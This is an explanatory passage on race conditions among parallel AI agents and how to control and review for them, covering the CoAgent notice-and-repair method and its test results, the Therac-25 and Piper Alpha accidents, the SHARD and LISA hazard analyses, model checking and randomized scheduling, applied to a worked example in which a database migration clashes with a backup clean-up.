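Nobody can unsend an email, and a payment may be impossible to recover. Mraz and colleagues suggest that outside systems should let agents make such changes tentatively and confirm them later, as a hotel holds a room until a guest pays. An unconfirmed change would expire by itself. B could do something similar by moving old backups to a temporary folder and deleting them a day later. But if the folder is on the same disk, this frees no space until the backups are deleted.

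### CoAgent: notices and repairs

Locks make agents wait, and optimistic control makes them start again. CoAgent instead tells an agent what has changed and lets it repair its own work. The method works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, software fixes an order for them, such as A then B. The final result should be the same as if they had run one at a time in that order.
2. Every tool declares what it reads and writes.
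3. Agents' changes normally take effect immediately.
4. When an agent reads something, it gets the version that fits its place in the order. B's view includes A's changes so far, but A's view leaves out B's.
5. If A changes something that B has already read, software sends B a notice with the new value. B decides whether the change matters and, if so, redoes only the affected steps.
6. If A writes to an item that B has already changed, software puts the two writes in the right order, using B's registered undo if necessary.
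7. An action that nobody can undo has to wait until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, because two-way notices could continue forever. Suppose x and y both start at 16. A must set x to half of y, and B must set y to half of x. A sets x to 8, so B sets y to 4. If A then got a notice that y had changed, it would set x to 2, and B would respond by setting y to 1. With notices only from A to B, they stop at x = 8 and y = 4, the same result as running A and then B.

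It is best to put the agent with the irreversible step last. In the shop example, if A comes first and the shop registers B2 as impossible to undo, CoAgent delays the deletion until A has finished. That leaves six possible orders, all safe. If B comes first, it can delete the backup at any time, and A gets a notice afterwards, which might arrive in the middle of A3, when A can't do much about it.

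Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's results are serializable under three assumptions. First, each agent would succeed if it ran alone. Second, agents act only through registered tools, whose declarations are accurate, and read any notices before their next action. Third, an agent that gets a notice correctly judges whether the change affects its work, then repairs exactly the right steps. The third assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because it makes a mathematical guarantee depend on a language model's judgement.

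### The test on ten workloads

To test CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five cluster-repair tasks from existing tests of agents and wrote a conflicting task for each. They ran every pair ten times under each kind of control, using DeepSeek's inexpensive V4 Flash model. A trial passed if its result matched that of running the two agents one after the other, in either order.

| Control | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Main result |
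|---|---|---|
| None | About 1.5× | Only 13% of trials passed |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | Pass rate within 5% of one at a time |

Two-phase locking and optimistic control prevented most of the errors, but either saved almost no time or lost some. Optimistic control used 1.83 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that model providers charge for) as running one agent at a time, while CoAgent used 1.15 times as many.

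The repair and trial release on the Kubernetes cluster, described in the previous section, were one of the ten pairs. With locks, the two agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds. B had to start again, and the run took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than the 50.2 seconds it took to run them in turn. Under optimistic control, B discarded about 32 seconds of work and the run took 63.7 seconds. With CoAgent, B got a notice as soon as A repaired the image that B had copied. B changed the image on its canary and kept everything else, and the run took 32.8 seconds, a second longer than with no control.

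In some ways, this comparison favours CoAgent. Every pair contained a deliberate conflict, which is when locks and restarts are least efficient. On tasks that seldom conflict, optimistic control would rarely have to discard anything. After a deadlock, the victim also restarted with its record cleared and had to work everything out again. An agent that kept its notes might have recovered faster.

CoAgent's errors came from the model. In five of its 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, but the rate could also be higher in messier work. In the group-order experiments described earlier, agents that could see the relevant request still went against it about a third of the time or more. Mistakes also accumulate in longer tasks. If an agent misjudges one notice in 20, it has about a 60% chance of handling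 ten in a row correctly. Each trial had two agents, so it is unclear how well the method works for a large team with many more notices.

CoAgent also needs a declared, reversible tool for every kind of change, which many systems don't have. Lyu and colleagues therefore added an agent that builds these tools on request but isn't allowed to change the system. Over 71 cluster tasks, it built 25 tools and found a working undo for all 12 that made changes. An agent using these tools completed 63 of the tasks, while one using ordinary commands completed 45. The list of tools worked as a checklist of things to examine, so the agent spent less time searching. The gain therefore had little to do with concurrency.

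### What each control leaves unsolved

Most systems will need more than one of these controls. For example, separate copies work well for writing code, but the agent that deploys the finished code is changing a live system and needs a version check or a lock.

| Hazard | Control | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents overwrite each other's changes to one item | Version check, using a number that software recorded | The later writer has to redo its change | Stale reads of other items |
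| Agents act on items that others are changing | Two-phase locking | Long waits and deadlocks | Changes by anyone who doesn't use the locks |
| Something changes during a long task | Optimistic control | Repeating the whole task | Live changes that software can't keep private |
| Something changes during a long task | Notices and selective repair | Declared tools with an undo for each change | Notices that the model misjudges |
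| Unfinished work gets mixed together | Separate copies | Merging, testing and more tokens | Clashes of meaning, and systems nobody can copy |
| A task fails partway through | Compensation | Preparing an undo before each step | Anything others have already done in response |
| An irreversible action happens too soon | Holding it until earlier agents finish | Waiting | A badly chosen order |

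## What a step-by-step review misses, and how to review for other orders

People have to notice a hazard before they can choose a lock or a version check for it. Reviewers usually look for hazards by reading a procedure from top to bottom and questioning each step, but both of the shop's lists look sound when read that way. A reviewer who reads them like this lacks four kinds of information.

| What the review leaves out | Example from the shop |
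|---|---|
| Steps in other plans | B2 deletes the backup that A1 checked |
| Changes by people and programs that have no list | A customer's change, accepted just before the pause, reaches the table during A3 |
| The time between steps | A reasons for several minutes after A2 while the pause runs down |
| How long a condition must hold | A needs the backup until A4 passes, not only at A1 |

Bridges and Clark's advice to skip any step that begins with "check" makes this worse. In the shop, a team would skip A1 and then list it as a safeguard for A3, without asking whether the backup still exists when A3 runs.

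### A correction made within eight seconds

Testing doesn't reliably make up for these omissions, as the Therac-25 radiation accidents showed. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with either X-rays or an electron beam. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, returned to the bottom of the screen and started the beam when the machine displayed "beam ready". The patient should have received 180 rads but got 16,500 to 25,000, according to later simulations, and died five months afterwards. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

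Several parts of the machine's software ran at the same time and shared data. The fault arose like this:

1. The operator entered X-ray mode and reached the bottom of the screen, so the software treated the entry as complete.
2. One part of the software read the mode and began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. That part looked for corrections only while it dealt with the first magnet.
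4. The operator changed the mode to electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up.
5. Another part of the software read the new mode and moved a turntable to the position for electrons.
6. The first part finished with the magnets, found the entry complete and kept its settings for X-rays.

The beam then started with a mixture of the two modes. A reviewer of the operator's instructions would have found nothing wrong with "correct the mode if necessary". The reviewer could have found the problem by asking what happens if she corrects the mode too quickly, but only if they also knew about the eight seconds.

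The machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident. Two engineers from its maker, AECL, then tested it for a day and couldn't reproduce the fault. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it once they realised that the speed of the typed correction mattered. Leveson and Turner report that the physicist had to practise before he could type fast enough. An AECL engineer then couldn't reproduce the fault until the physicist told him to hurry. AECL's quality assurance manager had told customers that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, but explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

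An older model, the Therac-20, had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students were using it, then gave no trouble for months. The students made more kinds of mistakes than experienced staff and corrected them in unusual ways, so they performed steps in orders that routine use didn't produce. No one was hurt, because separate electrical circuits blocked the beam. AECL had left such circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied largely on software.

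AECL also did a formal safety analysis in 1983, but apparently excluded software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10^-11 without justifying the number.

### SHARD: guide words for information

Engineers have tried to adapt HAZOP to software, where much of the danger lies in what one part of a system passes to another. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, developed a version called Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). It applies guide words to flows of information instead of steps, and it has five:

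- **Omission:** the information never arrives.
- **Commission:** information arrives when none should.
- **Early:** it arrives too soon, by the clock or relative to another event.
- **Late:** it arrives too late, by the clock or relative to another event.
- **Value:** it arrives on time but is wrong.

The analysts first make sure they understand the design. Then they repeat these steps for each flow:

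1. Write down what the flow should carry, when it should do so and how the receiver gets it.
2. Use each guide word to suggest deviations.
3. Look for causes in the flow and its source, in whatever feeds the source, and in whatever controls or schedules it.
4. Work out the effects, and note anything that would detect or limit them.
5. Accept the design with a written reason, ask for more information or recommend a change.

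In SHARD, analysts start with the system's outputs and work backwards. If an output can't do any harm, they can pass quickly over everything that feeds only that output. In the shop, this would mean starting with B2, the one step nobody can undo, and asking what has to be true when it runs.

| Trial of SHARD | Work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft maintenance and test unit | Five people covered seven flows in two days | Confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had not described |
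| Computer-assisted brakes | Two analysts spent about 300 hours on 73 deviations | Led to repeated changes in the design |
| Missile launchers on a frigate | Mainly two engineers | Quickly raised concerns the engineers already had, and they recommended adopting SHARD |
| Airbus system, partly designed | Retrospective study | Found a fault that the developers had discovered only in later testing |

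The Airbus study cost less than 4% of the cost of redeveloping the system after the developers found the fault. Pumfrey warns that this one fault distorts the comparison. He took part in most of the trials, and people who knew the systems well may have found problems more easily than outsiders.

The missile study is the closest to a plan with parallel agents. Two launchers at opposite ends of the ship exchanged messages so that they would never fire at the same time, in case their missiles' paths crossed overhead. The analysts had to consider many wrong sequences of messages, and "early" and "late" couldn't describe all of them. If the messages should arrive in the order ABCD and only A, B and D arrive, C is missing, not early or late. Omission and commission together can describe any wrong sequence. A reviewer of agents' messages therefore has to consider messages that never come or come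 twice, as well as those that come at the wrong time.

In the braking study, the analysts had planned to examine the software separately from the hardware and the operating system. They gave this up because several safety features worked by changing the system's timing, which depended on all three. Similarly, reviewing the text of an agent's plan without the software that runs it leaves out how long each call can take, whether that software retries calls, and when it delivers messages.

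### LISA: everything the programs share

Pumfrey's second method, Low-level Interaction Safety Analysis (LISA), starts from what programs share instead of what they do. He developed it for a military cockpit display that ran critical and less critical software on the same processors. The developers had to show that the less critical software couldn't interfere with the critical software.

The analysts first agree on what counts as acceptable and collect the design documents. They then examine timing events, such as timers and the signals that keep processors in step, and ask what happens if each one is missing, unwanted, early or late. They also examine physical resources, such as memory locations and the registers that control the hardware. They group similar resources and ask what happens if a program can't reach one it needs, can reach one it shouldn't, reaches one at the wrong moment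 or finds the wrong value there. For each credible failure, they write an argument for why the system stays safe.

LISA also separates resources that hold critical data from those that control access to that data. In the shop, the customer table holds critical data, and the pause in customer writes controls access to it. A fault in the pause can therefore harm the table even if every step that touches the table is correct.

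The analysts of the cockpit display assumed that the less critical software would do the worst thing it could at the worst moment, so their conclusions would still hold if someone rewrote that software. The same assumption is useful for people and programs that have no list. A reviewer of the shop could ask what happens if anything with permission to delete backups deletes last night's backup at 14:10. The answer exposes the hazard even if the reviewer has never seen B's list.

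LISA has had only one trial. It took about ten person-months of work over 30 months, including four person-months spent learning how the system worked, and produced 42 pages of tables and notes. The analysis found no safety problem in the design, but it led to clearer documents and extra self-tests. The trial is therefore evidence that one analyst can complete such a review with the developers' help, but it provides little evidence of how many races the method would find.

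The analyst could also list every shared resource, because the computer's memory had a fixed map. An agent that can search the web and run its own commands has no comparable map.

### Two permits for one pump

Oil and chemical companies face the same problem when production, maintenance and construction happen at the same time. They call these simultaneous operations and often review them with a grid that lists every activity along both the top and the side. Each cell shows whether two activities can go on together, can do so under certain conditions, or can't. A grid for the shop would have one cell for "migration and clean-up". Filling it in makes someone consider the pair, but "not at the same time" would be stricter than necessary, because B can safely delete the backup once A4 has passed.

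The Piper Alpha disaster shows what can happen when nobody makes the comparison. On 6 July 1988, workers on this North Sea oil platform removed a safety valve from a pump's pipework and covered the opening with a metal plate. One permit covered the valve work, and another covered maintenance that had not yet started on the pump itself. That evening the platform's other pump stopped and wouldn't restart. The night shift knew about the maintenance permit but not the missing valve, and decided that the first pump was fit to use. Flammable liquid leaked from the covered opening and exploded, and 167 people died.

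Lord Cullen's public inquiry considered this sequence the most likely. Much else made the disaster worse, including fire pumps that nobody could start and neighbouring platforms that kept sending oil. Each permit made sense by itself. The permit for the valve implied that the pump had to stay off until the valve was back, but nothing connected that condition to the permit the night shift was looking at.

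A list of every open permit affecting the pump would have shown the connection. For agents, too, it helps to organise a review by shared item as well as by task, so that a reviewer who looks up "last night's backup" finds every plan that relies on it or can change it.

### How many steps a race needs

With many subagents, comparing every combination of steps is impractical. But most races that people find in ordinary software involve only a few threads, which are separate lines of activity within a program. Lu, Park and colleagues (2008), in *Learning from Mistakes*, examined 105 concurrency bugs in four large programs, including the MySQL database and the Mozilla browser, and counted how many threads each bug needed to occur.

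| What was enough to trigger the bug | Bugs |
|---|---|
| One or two threads | 101 of 105 (96%) |
| A particular order among at most four accesses | 97 of 105 (92%) |

An access here means reading or writing memory, or taking or releasing a resource such as a lock. Some of the programs ran hundreds of threads, and heavy use made certain bugs more likely to appear, but two threads running in the wrong order were enough to trigger nearly every bug.

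This makes the search small enough for a computer to complete. Five subagents with ten steps each have about 4.8 × 10^31 possible interleavings, but there are only 230,300 ways to choose four of the 50 steps. Each group of four has at most 24 orders, so there are at most about 5.5 million cases to check.

The sample probably contains too many simple bugs. Lu and colleagues searched bug reports for words such as "race" and "deadlock", then kept only those with a clear explanation and a fix, so bugs that nobody understood are missing. One line in an agent's plan can also contain thousands of accesses, so four accesses don't correspond to four lines.

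Two other results matter for agents. A third of the bugs that weren't deadlocks (25 of 74) involved more than one variable. A reviewer who considers each shared item separately could miss faults like these. The faulty trial release on the Kubernetes cluster, for instance, involved both an image and a list of services. Two of the four bugs that needed steps from more than two threads depended on something outside the program. One of them appeared only if another program changed the same file.

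Outside events matter even more in operating systems. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 bugs in the core of the Linux operating system. Two threads or fewer were enough to trigger 98.5% of them, but 27.5% appeared only when a specific interrupt occurred. An interrupt is a signal, often from hardware, that makes the processor pause its current work. For an agent, the equivalent might be a customer's order or a time limit running out. Comparing plans two at a time is therefore a reasonable start only if the reviewer also treats such events as plans, each with a step or two.

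### Letting a computer try the orders

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach. The reviewer gives it a starting state, the steps that are possible in each state, and a condition that must never occur. The checker tries each possible step from the starting state, then each possible step from the resulting states, and skips any state it has already explored. If it reaches a state where the forbidden condition holds, it reports the steps that led there.

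In the shop, A can have finished between zero and five steps and B between zero and two, which gives 18 combinations. There is one more state, in which A has stopped because it found no backup. A state is forbidden if the backup is gone when A has finished A1 but A4 has not passed. Three of the 19 states are forbidden, and the checker could report the sequence A1, B1, B2, which leads to one of them.

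Many orders pass through the same states, so checking states rather than orders saves more work as the plan grows. Five subagents with ten steps each have only 11^5, or 161,051, combinations of progress. The number of states is higher if the order of steps also affects the files' contents. Khan's model checker, for example, checked 20.8 million states to verify the S-Bus design with just three agents.

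A model checker examines the reviewer's description of the plan, not the agents themselves. If the description checks that the backup exists at A1 but not at any other step, the checker will report no errors.

Other tools control the order of steps in real software. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2008) describes CHESS, which takes over the scheduling of a program's threads and runs the program through possible interleavings. A developer could test agents similarly on a copy of the shop, using software that holds every tool call and releases the calls in a chosen order.

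When there are too many orders to try, the tester can choose them at random. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, give a method with a known minimum chance of success. It needs three numbers: n, the number of threads; k, the total number of steps; and d, the depth of the bug. The depth is the smallest number of "this before that" requirements that are enough to trigger the bug. The shop's fault has a depth of two, because A1 must come before B2, and B2 before A4. In each test run, the method works as follows:

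1. Give every thread a random priority.
2. Choose d − 1 of the k steps at random.
3. Always run the thread with the highest priority, unless it is waiting for something.
4. On reaching a chosen step, move the thread that is running to the bottom of the order.

The chance of triggering the bug in one run is at least

1 / (n × k^(d−1))

Roughly, the chance that the right thread starts with the lowest priority is 1/n, and the chance that any one switch falls at exactly the right step is 1/k. For the shop, n = 2, k = 7 and d = 2, so the chance of finding the fault in one run is at least 1/14, or about 7%. After 41 runs, the chance of having found it would be above 95%.

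The actual chance is higher, because the switch doesn't have to fall at one exact step. A must start with the higher priority, which happens half the time. The switch to B must then come after A1, A2 or A3, which are three of the seven possible places. That gives a chance of 3/14, or about 21%, per run, so 13 runs would be enough for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

For a plan this small, tossing a coin before each step to choose which subagent goes next would do even better, finding the fault in 56% of runs. But coin tosses rarely find a fault that requires one subagent to get far ahead of another. If one subagent must finish 22 steps before another takes its first, coin tosses produce that order about once in four million runs. Burckhardt and colleagues' method produces it half the time with two subagents, because it lets one of them run until something stops it.

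The guarantee is harder to apply to agents, since it assumes that the same order of steps always gives the same result, and a language model may choose different steps the next time. The tester could replay recorded tool calls instead of running the model again, which would be much cheaper, but then the agents couldn't react to anything they found. Larger plans also need many more runs. With five subagents, 50 steps and a depth of two, each run has at least a 1 in 250 chance of finding the fault, and the tester would need about 750 runs to be 95% sure of finding it.

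### The shop's plan, pair by pair

None of the agent studies described earlier applies guide words across parallel plans. The procedure below combines parts of SHARD, LISA and the study of simultaneous operations. It has not been tested, so we do not know whether it finds more faults than an ordinary review.

1. Fix the version of every list, and add relevant activities that nobody has written down.
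2. For each shared item, list the steps that read it and the steps that write it.
3. For each condition that a plan relies on, write down when it must start to hold and when it can end.
4. Pair each condition with every outside step that could break it.
5. Apply the timing words to each pair, and record the cause, consequence and control.
6. Add the controls to the lists and review the affected pairs again.

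In the shop, the first step adds four activities to the original seven steps:

- **R:** subagent A restores the customer table from the backup if the change goes wrong.
- **C:** a customer saves a change.
- **T:** the time limit ends the pause in customer writes.
- **M:** someone marks a backup as in use.

| Shared item | Steps that read it | Steps that write it |
|---|---|---|
| Last night's backup | A1, R | B2 |
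| Marks on the backups | B1 | M, B2 |
| Customer table | A3, A4 | A3, R, C |
| Pause in customer writes | C | A2, A5, T |

R belongs to A's list, and C, T and M each count as a separate list. That gives 39 pairs of steps from different lists, of which only 12 conflict under Bernstein's conditions.

Those 12 don't include A3 and T, because A3 relies on the pause being in force but never reads the pause setting. Yet the time limit running out during A3 is one of the worst things that can happen. A3 and B2 don't conflict either, because A3 doesn't read the backup. The reviewer therefore also needs the list of conditions.

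| Condition | Must hold from | Must hold until | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup exists | A1 | A4 passes, or R finishes | B2 |
| Customer writes are paused | A2 | A5, or R finishes | T |
| No customer's change reaches the table | Start of A3 | A5, or R finishes | C |
| The backup is not marked as in use | B1 | B2 | M |

The timing words then give the worksheet below. It leaves out combinations that make no sense or repeat another row.

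| Pair and word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup and B2: before | B2 runs before A1 | B starts first | A stops, and no data is at risk | Accept; A reports the missing backup |
| Backup and B2: after | B2 runs between A1 and A4 | The main agent starts A and B together | A can't restore the table | B2 waits for a message that A4 has passed |
| Backup and B2: early | A4 fails, and B2 runs before R finishes | B waits for the test to end, not to pass | The table is only partly restored | A sends the message only after a pass |
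| Backup and B2: late | B2 still hasn't run when the next backup needs the space | A crashes, or its message never arrives | The next backup fails | After a set time, B asks a person and deletes nothing |
| Backup and B2: too short | A4 passes after testing only a few rows | The test takes a sample | B deletes the only good copy | Test every row, or keep the backup until the next one is complete |
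| Pause and T: too long | A3 is still running when the pause ends | The change can take 25 minutes | Customers alter a half-changed table | Pause for 30 minutes; the database refuses A's writes once the pause ends |
| Pause and T: early | The time limit from an earlier attempt ends a new pause | A failed and started again | Customers alter a half-changed table | Number the pauses, so that a time limit ends only its own |
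| Table and C: late | A change accepted before A2 arrives during A3 | A server is slow | The change disappears, or A3 fails | A2 finishes only when all earlier changes have |
| Table and C: after | R runs after customers have resumed saving changes | Someone finds a fault after A5 | R erases the new changes | A person decides; the shop keeps a record of changes |
| Marks and M: after | M comes after B1 | Someone else needs the backup | B deletes a backup in use | The delete command checks the mark in the same atomic operation |

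A reviewer with only A's list could find the sixth of these deviations, since the list includes both the 20-minute pause and the 25-minute change. They might also question how thorough the test is. To find the others, they would need B's list, knowledge of an activity that nobody wrote down, or knowledge of how the software works.

The message from A removes all nine unsafe orders, but it also creates a hazard, because B may now wait so long that the next backup has no room. This is why the reviewer rechecks the affected pairs in the last step of the procedure. The reviewer should also look for circular waits. Here B waits for A, but nothing in A's list waits for B, so the message can't cause a deadlock.

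Some entries in the table of conditions call for a decision that a reviewer can't make alone. For example, B may delete the backup as soon as A4 passes, but faults in a customer table are sometimes found days later. Keeping the backup longer makes the data safer but takes up disk space for that time.

Two people are probably better than one for this work. In the braking study, Pumfrey found that an analyst working alone got much less done per hour than two working together, and kept doubting the results. A full team would be slow at this level of detail. Five subagents with ten steps each give 1,000 pairs of steps to review, which would take a team about 140 hours if it spent eight and a half minutes on each pair, about as long as the Phillips team spent on each step. Software should therefore sort the pairs by shared item first, so that people read only those that could matter.

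### Unknown reads and changing plans

The procedure depends on knowing what each step reads, and agents decide much of that as they go. In one of Khan's tests, software could detect only about a quarter of agents' reads within a single step, and in TOCTOU-Bench it found at most a quarter of the vulnerable tasks. A reviewer who works from a written plan will miss reads too.

The reviewer can assume that a step reads more than its description suggests, which is safe but produces many pairs that don't matter. LISA's approach needs less guesswork because it relies on permissions, which are usually on record, rather than on predictions of what a step will read. The reviewer starts with the few items whose loss would be serious, finds out which people or programs have permission to change them, and assumes that any of them might do so at any moment.

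A reviewer who compares plans two at a time can also miss faults that need three participants, such as the receipt saved to a closed batch, unless they follow the arrows from pair to pair.

An agent may also change its plan while running it. After an error, it may add a step, skip one or rewrite the remaining steps. A review of the plan applies only to the version the reviewers read. The analysts in the braking study had a similar problem when they tried to continue as if their recommended changes were already in the design, and their analysis matched no version of it.

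When a step changes, the reviewer only has to recheck the pairs that include it. If one of five subagents adds an eleventh step to its list, the reviewer has to compare that step with the 40 steps on the other lists, but can leave the original 1,000 pairs alone. However, an agent that changes its plan won't normally wait for people to make those 40 comparisons.

For serious hazards, the control therefore belongs in the software that manages the shared item rather than in the plan. If the instruction to wait for A's message exists only in B's list, it disappears when B rewrites the list. If the backup software blocks deletion of any file that another plan has a claim on, the block remains whatever B's new list contains.
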